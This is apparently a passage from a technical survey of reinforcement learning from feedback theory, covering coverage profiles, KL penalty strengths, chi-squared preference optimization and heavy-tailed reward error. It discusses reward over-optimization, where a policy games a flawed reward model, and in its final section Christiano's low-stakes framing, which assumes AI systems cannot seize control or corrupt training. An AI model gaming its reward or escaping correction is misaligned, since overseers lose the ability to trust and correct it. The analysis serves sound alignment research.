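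A model can also reach new answers by getting better at steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate per step to 95 percent, and the model would then solve the long problem about 13 percent of the time. It would have learned no new kind of step, but pass@256 would rise from about 3 percent to nearly 100 percent.

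### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Yue and colleagues mainly compare totals, which can fall even when training makes some new problems solvable. In their own data on 51 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, for example, the trained model solved one problem that the base model had not, but failed four that the base model had solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* counts gains and losses separately, so it can report newly solvable problems even when the total falls.

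The amount of exploration also matters. The 450-step run used 128 prompts per step with 8 responses each, or about 230 responses per training problem. If the base model answers a problem correctly with probability p = 0.001, 230 samples from it would include a correct answer only about 21 percent of the time. The learner therefore had little chance to find answers that the base model misses in 256 samples, unless practice on other problems made them more likely. GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, because all the rewards are equal. With p = 0.001 and 16 responses per group, every response fails about 98 percent of the time.

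The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. This agrees with the calculation from p. Training can quickly amplify an answer that appears once in 100 samples, but one that appears once in a billion needs help from easier problems or a teacher. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

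These experiments used small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters. Stronger models presumably have a higher p on the same problems, but the same question would arise for harder problems.

### What pre-training does for coverage

A model learns to predict text before anyone fine-tunes it, and nothing in that objective mentions coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that it improves coverage anyway. They measure this with the coverage profile:

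Cov_N(π‖π̂) = the probability that π(a|x)/π̂(a|x) is at least N, for prompts drawn at random and responses drawn from π.

Here π is the policy to be covered, and π̂ is the model meant to cover it. Unlike C*, the profile measures how often large ratios occur. In the three-response example, the ratios are 0.54, 2.4 and 29.5, so Cov_N(π*‖π0) is 0.295 for every N from 3 to 29 and zero for N = 30. Chen and colleagues prove that a small Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to come close to π's success rate with about N samples.

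KL divergence gives only a weak bound on the profile, Cov_N ≤ KL(π‖π̂)/(log N − 1). For a divergence of 10, the bound guarantees Cov_N ≤ 0.1 only when N is at least e^101. The divergence for a whole response tends to grow with its length, which makes the bound weaker.

Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose a rare response makes up 0.1 percent of the data distribution, and a sample of 1,000 texts doesn't include it. A model fitted to this sample by maximum likelihood may give the response zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001, because the model covers the other 99.9 percent of the distribution.

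The main theorem extends this to general models. Let π_D be the distribution that produced the training data and π̂ the model that maximizes the likelihood of n samples. The model class must contain π_D. Let M(α) be the number of policies needed to approximate every log-probability in the class to within α. Then, for N ≥ 8 and any α > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N(π_D‖π̂) is at most of order

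(1/log N)·[log M(α)/n + α] + [log M(c·log N) + log(1/δ)]/n,

where c is a constant. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second term needs only a very coarse approximation of the class, to within c·log N.

The proof relies on how much log-likelihood a model loses on each text it fails to cover. If π̂ makes a training text N times less likely than π_D does, that text lowers its log-likelihood by log N relative to π_D. A model that misses a share Cov_N of the texts would therefore lose about n·Cov_N·log N in total. The maximum-likelihood model cannot fit the training data worse than π_D, so this loss must be small enough for random variation on the other texts to offset it. This limits Cov_N to about log M/(n·log N), plus the second term.

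The bound does not depend directly on the length of the text, although M can vary with length. For a model with d fixed features, the bound is of order d/n up to logarithms, while the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length. But the theorem assumes exact maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can worsen with length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and that rescaling the gradients removes this dependence.

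The researchers trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on two classes of graphs that required opposite rules, with 90 percent of the examples from one class. The KL divergence from π_D fell throughout, but coverage improved and then worsened as the model came to favor the common class. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than the divergence did. In another experiment, with paths through 8, 16 or 24 layers, the final divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not change.

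These experiments confirm the mechanism in a setting where the researchers designed π_D and could calculate its probabilities. The results also suggest that the checkpoint with the lowest prediction error may not be the best π0 for reinforcement learning.

The theorem concerns coverage of the training data, so it helps only if good answers are reasonably common there. If 10 percent of the responses under π_D are correct and Cov_{N/10} is ε, the failure rate from imperfect coverage is at most about 10ε. If only 1 response in 1,000 is correct, the bound is 1,000ε, which is useful only if ε is below 0.001. Pre-training can therefore explain why models cover the kinds of answers people often write, but not why they would cover a solution that hardly anyone has written.

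### Penalty strengths in use

The theory also requires a KL penalty strong enough to matter. The experiments of Xiong and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues used β = 0.1 (η = 10). Reasoning training often uses far weaker penalties. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.0001, and Yue and colleagues used no KL term in their controlled runs, except in one comparison with β = 0.001.

Many of the bounds contain a factor of e^η, which is very large at these settings. With β = 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, η = 1/β = 50 and e^η is about 5 × 10²¹. The table compares this worst case with the actual ratio of π* to π0 for a correct answer when rewards are 0 or 1.

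| β | η | Worst case, e^η | Ratio if p = 0.1 | Ratio if p = 0.001 | Ratio if p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 10 | 957 | 21,600 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9 × 10⁴³⁴² | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The ratio stops growing because probabilities cannot exceed one. If π0 gives a correct answer 10 percent of the time, π* can make correct answers at most 10 times as common. To reach a ratio near e^50, a response would need a much higher reward than almost everything else π0 produces and a probability under π0 well below 2 × 10⁻²².

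A similar limit applies to graded rewards. If a share s of π0's responses have rewards within g of the maximum, no response can become more than e^(ηg)/s times as likely. With η = 50, s = 0.01 and g = 0.05, this limit is about 1,200. A bound that uses C* can therefore be informative even when a bound that uses e^η or e^(2η), such as the one for greedy sampling, is useless.

A weak penalty still removes most of the fast rate's advantage, whatever the coverage. The fast rate begins when the loss falls below about β, which equals 1/η. For β = 0.02, this threshold is two percentage points of accuracy if we ignore the KL term. For β = 0.0001, it is a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect with a benchmark of a few hundred problems. For a target loss of 0.01, the fast rate has no advantage when β is 0.01 or lower.

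GRPO further weakens the penalty relative to the reward because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If half the responses in a group are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the reward gap between correct and incorrect responses becomes 2. If 1 of 16 is correct, the gap becomes about 4.1. The effective η in NVIDIA's runs was therefore at least 20,000.

At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 from π0 lowers the regularized reward by only 0.01. Yet Liu and colleagues found that the model's outputs quickly lost variety without a penalty, and that even this weak one reduced the loss. Such a weak penalty barely changes π* on problems the model can solve, so the benefit probably comes from how it changes the course of training.

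Yue and colleagues got a different result with β = 0.001. Pass@1 was similar to training without a penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. One of the two experiments started from a model already trained on long reasoning examples and the other from a base model, and they measured variety differently. Together they leave it unclear whether a weak penalty preserves coverage.

Liu and colleagues also replaced π0 with a recent version of the trained model whenever progress stalled. These resets let the policy move away from the original checkpoint without accumulating a penalty, so the effective η grows with each one, as it does in REBEL. Regret measured relative to the latest reference policy would not include the distance the policy moved in earlier stages.

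Measured divergences also suggest that training does more than select good answers. Returning only the best 1 percent of π0's responses requires a KL divergence of at least log 100 ≈ 4.6. The models in Song and colleagues' summarization experiments had divergences about six times as large or larger, yet won at most about half of their comparisons. Much of this divergence probably came from changes in wording or length that did not improve the summaries.

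### Which conditions are plausible

Coverage of the optimal policy looks plausible for problems with checkable answers that the base model sometimes solves. Qwen2.5-7B solved about 96 percent of the MATH problems and 69 percent of the Omni-MATH problems within 256 samples, so the ratio of π* to π0 is probably no more than a few hundred for most of the problems it solved. But a single problem that the base model has a tiny probability p of solving can make C* very large. An average over prompts, or the coverage profile, would describe these models better.

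For open-ended writing, π0 may well produce good responses often, because supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate people's answers. A developer could check this by scoring samples from π0 with a reward model, then use the limit for graded rewards to convert the scores into a bound on coverage. This requires a reward model that ranks the best responses correctly, and the results of Brown and colleagues on MATH give reason to doubt that reward models do.

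Global coverage is implausible for any task that involves long texts, and local coverage is not much more plausible at the penalty strengths in use. For rewards between 0 and 1, the analysis by Song and colleagues requires coverage of all policies within a KL divergence of 2η from the reference policy, which is 100 at β = 0.02. A limit that large hardly restricts the probability ratio for any rare response.

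A developer cannot determine reward-based coverage (D²) or the eluder dimension from samples. Both depend on the reward class, and D² also depends on the most poorly covered response among all possible texts. A developer with a fixed set of features can estimate how much each one varies under π0. But if a feature never appears in the samples, the developer can't tell whether it is missing from all good responses or only from those π0 tends to generate.

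Similarly, Chen and colleagues note that the coverage profile of the training data cannot be estimated directly for ordinary text, because the probability that people would write a given text is unknown. It can be estimated in distillation, where the data come from a teacher model whose probabilities are available.

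## What low regularized regret does not guarantee

Good coverage helps a learner reach π*, but the KL penalty means that π* still sometimes gives worse responses. In the three-response example, a learner that plays π* for 10,000 rounds has zero regularized regret but collects about 4,980 less reward than the maximum of 10,000.

If the reward measures quality correctly, the penalty loses half of the available quality, but staying near π0 might prevent a worse outcome when the reward model is unreliable on rare responses.

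### How much reward the penalty gives up

No policy π has a higher J than π*. Writing out J(π) ≤ J(π*) and rearranging gives

reward of π − reward of π* ≤ [KL(π‖π0) − KL(π*‖π0)]/η ≤ KL(π‖π0)/η.

The reward of a learned policy with regularized loss ε falls short of π's by at most KL(π‖π0)/η + ε. KL(π‖π0) is log 100 ≈ 4.6 for the policy that always gives the third response. The table compares the bound with the actual shortfall of π*.

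| η | Bound, 4.6/η | Actual shortfall of π* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.0002 |

The actual shortfall shrinks much faster than the bound because the third response is better than the others by a wide margin. A learner can't rely on this if the margin is unknown in advance. Suppose π0 gives each of two responses with probability 1/2, and their rewards differ by g. Then the average reward of π* falls short of the better response's reward by g/(1 + e^(ηg)). This shortfall is largest when g is about 1.28/η, where it is about 0.28/η. To keep it below ε for every g, η must be at least about 0.28/ε.

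This requirement removes the fast rate, as it does for entropy bonuses in pure exploration. To come within ε of the reward of π, a developer can set η = 2·KL(π‖π0)/ε, which keeps the penalty on π to at most ε/2, and then train to a regularized loss of ε/2. At the fast rate, this takes about 4·KL(π‖π0)/ε² samples, ignoring constants and log N_R. For the policy that always gives the third response, that is about 1,800 samples for ε = 0.1 and 184,000 for ε = 0.01.

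The same happens to regret. Over T rounds, the penalty can reduce total reward by up to T·KL(π‖π0)/η, and the bound of Ji and colleagues adds regret from learning of about η·K for K responses, ignoring logarithms. If KL(π‖π0) is about 1, the sum is smallest near η = √(T/K), where it is about 2√(KT). Their logarithmic regime ends at this value of η.

### Scoring only the top-ranked response

Kang argues that regularized regret is too demanding when a developer only needs the learned reward to identify the best response. Kang's alternative, temperature-zero regret, is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response with the highest learned reward. Suppose the learner in the three-response example estimates the third reward as 0.6 instead of 1.0. Its tilted policy has a regularized loss of 0.037, but its temperature-zero regret is zero because the third response still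 has the highest learned reward.

Kang proves two results for exact greedy learning from comparisons. With fixed data from π0, expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially in the number of comparisons, so reaching ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. With online data, total expected regret stays below a constant however many rounds the learner plays. Both results require realizability and two further conditions:

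- The reward class is compact, which implies that a finite number of its members can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. Rewards must also vary continuously across responses.
- For every reward in the class and almost every prompt, the best response beats all others that π0 can give by at least a fixed margin.

The proof uses the margin to ensure that two reward functions have the same best responses if they differ by less than half the margin everywhere. By compactness, there are then only finitely many ways to assign best responses to prompts. A learned reward therefore either gives the correct choice on almost every prompt or has at least some minimum regret. In the second case, it also predicts comparisons measurably worse than the true reward does. The probability that it still fits the data better shrinks exponentially, so the sum of these probabilities over all rounds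 is finite.

The constants are again very large. Suppose π0 gives two responses equally often, and the class contains one reward function that scores the first response 0.5 higher and another that scores the second 0.5 higher. For an expected regret of 0.01, Kang's offline bound requires about 260,000 comparisons, whereas a majority vote would need about 130. The online bound is much weaker because it also allows for the difference between the current policy and π0. With η = 5, the bound on total regret is about 1.3 billion, so it is uninformative for the first 2.5 billion rounds.

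### Near-equivalent texts

The margin condition is implausible for most written answers. The best answer to a prompt usually has many variants that differ by a comma or a synonym and have almost the same reward. If two texts' rewards differ by 0.001, raters prefer the better text 50.025 percent of the time, and a majority vote needs about 17 million direct comparisons to identify the better one with 98 percent confidence.

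Kang defends the condition by arguing that it restricts attention to differences people can notice. However, if raters can't tell two texts apart, the Bradley-Terry model gives the texts nearly equal rewards, which violates the condition. A developer could ignore reward differences below 0.001 because confusing such texts does little harm. But the learner might then lose up to 0.001 in every round, so its total loss would no longer have a fixed limit.

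The condition is easier to adapt to questions with right and wrong answers. No single response is best because all correct answers tie, but choosing any of them loses no reward. A gap between correct and incorrect answers would probably suffice for a similar proof.

The margin condition is also hard to satisfy with ordinary reward models. Gradual changes to a network's weights can turn any of its reward functions into any other. If two of these functions have different best responses to a prompt, the top two responses must tie at some point during the change, which the condition forbids. The network's reward functions can therefore satisfy the condition only if they all agree on the best response to almost every prompt, and then there is nothing to learn about which response is best.

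Kang's simulation used prompts with five features, six possible responses and linear rewards. To satisfy the margin condition for the true reward, Kang searched random problems for one in which the best response's reward exceeded the second-best's by at least 0.2 on each of 20,000 prompts. The first 46 problems failed, and the 47th passed with a smallest lead of 0.27 and an average lead of 1.90. Even with only six responses, almost every problem Kang tried had a near-tie on at least one prompt.

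On the selected problem, greedy learning's average regret per round was close to zero before round 100 for η = 1, 2 and 3. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). Kang notes that the fitted class violates the margin condition because it includes a reward function that scores all six responses equally. The learner can therefore identify best responses quickly without the full condition, at least on an easy problem.

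These results concern the response that the learned reward ranks highest, but the tilted policy still loses true reward by sampling other responses. To benefit from them, a developer would have to search all the texts π0 can produce for the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N sampling approximates this search, but a search over many samples is also more likely to select rare texts that the reward model overrates.

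### Reward errors that more data do not remove

Suppose the reward model in the three-response example must give the second and third responses the same score. With unlimited ratings from π0, that score is 0.55, the average of the two rewards weighted by how often π0 gives each response. The model's mean squared error under π0 is only about 0.002. But its tilted policy gives the excellent third response 4 percent of the time and has a regularized loss of 0.045 per round, about half that of the untrained reference policy. Because realizability fails, regularized regret grows in proportion to T, and more ratings from π0 don't change this.

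Overrating a bad response can do more damage. Suppose π0 also gives a worthless fourth response once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores it 1.1. With η = 5, the tilted policy gives this response 0.5 percent of the time. With η = 50, which corresponds to a penalty strength that some developers use (β = 0.02), it does so 60 percent of the time, and the average true reward falls from nearly 1.0 to 0.40. Researchers call this over-optimization, meaning that the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. Clipping scores at 1 would reduce the worthless response's share from 60 percent to 1 percent.

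Over-optimization can also occur when the reward class contains the true reward but the data cover some responses poorly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, illustrate this with n comparisons between samples from π0 and four possible responses:

- A safe response has reward 0.5, and π0 gives it half the time.
- Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each. One has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which.
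- A worthless response accounts for the remaining probability.

With n = 1,000, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then has to guess which one is good. If it guesses wrong and η = 20, the KL-tilted policy gives the bad rare response 96 percent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.02. It gives the safe response only 4 percent of the time, down from 50 percent under π0, even though that response is common in the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why DPO sometimes reduces the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses it trains on.

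This example shows a failure only under weak penalties. With η = log n ≈ 6.9, the KL-tilted policy would give the safe response 94 percent of the time despite the wrong guess. Huang and colleagues use a more complicated construction to show that DPO can fail at every penalty strength.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If the estimated reward differences have mean squared error s under π0, their average error under π is at most of order √(C_π·s), where C_π is C_avg, the average of π(a|x)/π0(a|x) over responses drawn from π. The chi-squared divergence equals (C_π − 1)/2, so the added penalty directly discourages the large values of C_π that make the reward estimate unreliable.

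With a penalty of β·C_π, the learner can overestimate its own policy's value by at most

√(C_π·s) − β·C_π ≤ s/(4β),

however far the policy moves from π0. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. On the other hand, the penalty makes the learner undervalue a good policy π by about β·C_π. Choosing β to balance these two costs gives a shortfall in true reward of order √(C_π·s). Since s is of order 1/n, coming within ε of the reward of π takes on the order of C_π/ε² comparisons.

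This is the slow rate, but it applies to true reward with no KL term and depends only on how well π0 covers the policy π that the learner is trying to match. In the three-response example, C_π is 100 for the policy that always gives the third response. The best β depends on C_π, which the developer usually doesn't know, and a default choice raises the requirement to C_π²/ε². The guarantee also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that if no reward function represents the raters' preferences, covering the best policy is no longer enough, even with unlimited data.

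The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z, where z = π(a|x)/π0(a|x), with z + log z, and it clips the resulting differences in implied reward. In the four-response example with n = 1,000 and η = 20, the optimal policy under the combined penalty gives the safe response more than 99 percent of the time, even if the learner guesses wrong about the rare responses.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

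| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The experiment shows that χPO tolerates long training and weak penalties much better than DPO. It doesn't show that χPO produces a better model when the developer tunes both methods, since their best results differ by less than the standard errors. The same β also restrains χPO more strongly than DPO, and χPO's policies stayed much closer to π0.

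InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative to best-of-N sampling, later applied the same penalty to choosing among samples from π0.

### Heavy-tailed reward error

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance that a draw exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

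For example, suppose the score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under π0. A policy can raise this probability to 10/t by giving more weight to all responses that score above t, which increases the average score by at least 10.

| Threshold t | Probability under π0 | New probability | KL divergence from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

As t grows, the divergence approaches zero, but the gain in score does not. If the score instead exceeded t with probability e^(−t), the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

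If true quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from π0 must have nearly the same average quality as π0, but the error can still make its score arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the training process.

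The fast-rate theorems exclude this case by assuming bounded rewards. With a heavy-tailed score, the average of exp(η·U) under π0 is infinite, so the formula for π* does not define a policy. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 can raise the average score by at most about 0.012. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe but point out that clipping can distort the goal. For instance, a trading system trained on clipped profits would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

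Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, although Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy returning it 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of about 13, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. A policy with the same divergence could instead return only the best of roughly 600,000 responses from π0.

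Light tails don't rule out over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score has random error only when quality is between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors, so selecting for them cannot raise average quality above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

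Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that optimizing a learned reward too far reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because responses with large reward errors also tend to be bad in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works with imperfect reward models.

### Total error in low-stakes alignment

Regret bounds are most relevant to AI safety when no single mistake is disastrous. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if we care only about a system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that AI systems be unable to seize control or corrupt the training process before people can correct them.

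Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference in U_t between any two outputs, and let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before training on new data takes effect. Christiano's goal is total utility within order

ρ·k·√T

of what an aligned model would achieve over T decisions. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, this allows a loss of 100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 percent of the largest possible loss. Over 100 million decisions, it allows 1 percent.

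In the argument, the AI's decisions replace the aligned model's one at a time. Each replacement changes utility by the difference in U_t between the two outputs, so the total loss is the sum of these differences. If the developer could measure U_t exactly, online training could minimize the differences directly. Gradient descent has regret of order √T for convex losses, and Christiano expects similar behavior from neural networks but does not prove it. When inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining limits the loss. The main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective.

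A logarithmic bound on regularized regret grows more slowly than √T, but it compares the learner with π* instead of an aligned model, so it helps directly only if π* is itself an acceptable model. If the aligned model in the three-response example always gives the third response, π* loses about 4,980 over 10,000 rounds. With ρ = k = 1, Christiano's goal allows a loss of order 100. A developer could raise η in proportion to √T, which reduces the loss from the penalty to order √T but raises the loss from learning to the same order. This can meet the goal if the other assumptions hold, but it gives up the advantage of the logarithmic rate.

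Zero regularized regret doesn't rule out rare catastrophes either. If the example also included a harmful response with reward 0 that π0 gives once in a million samples, π* with η = 5 would still give it about once in 5 million samples. If its harm outweighs a million good responses, rewards between 0 and 1 can represent it only by making all differences between ordinary responses tiny. Letting rewards range over a million units would multiply the sample sizes for two-stage sampling by B² = 10¹². The theorems' bounded rewards therefore come close to assuming that the stakes are low.

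The bandit model also draws prompts from a fixed distribution, whereas in Christiano's setting an AI system's decisions can change the situations it faces later. The model assumes an immediate rating that is correct on average, but U_t includes consequences that may take years to appear. Christiano warns that even if safeguards slow every large change, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand. If raters approved each of those decisions, a learner could have low regret measured by their ratings while the total harm kept growing.
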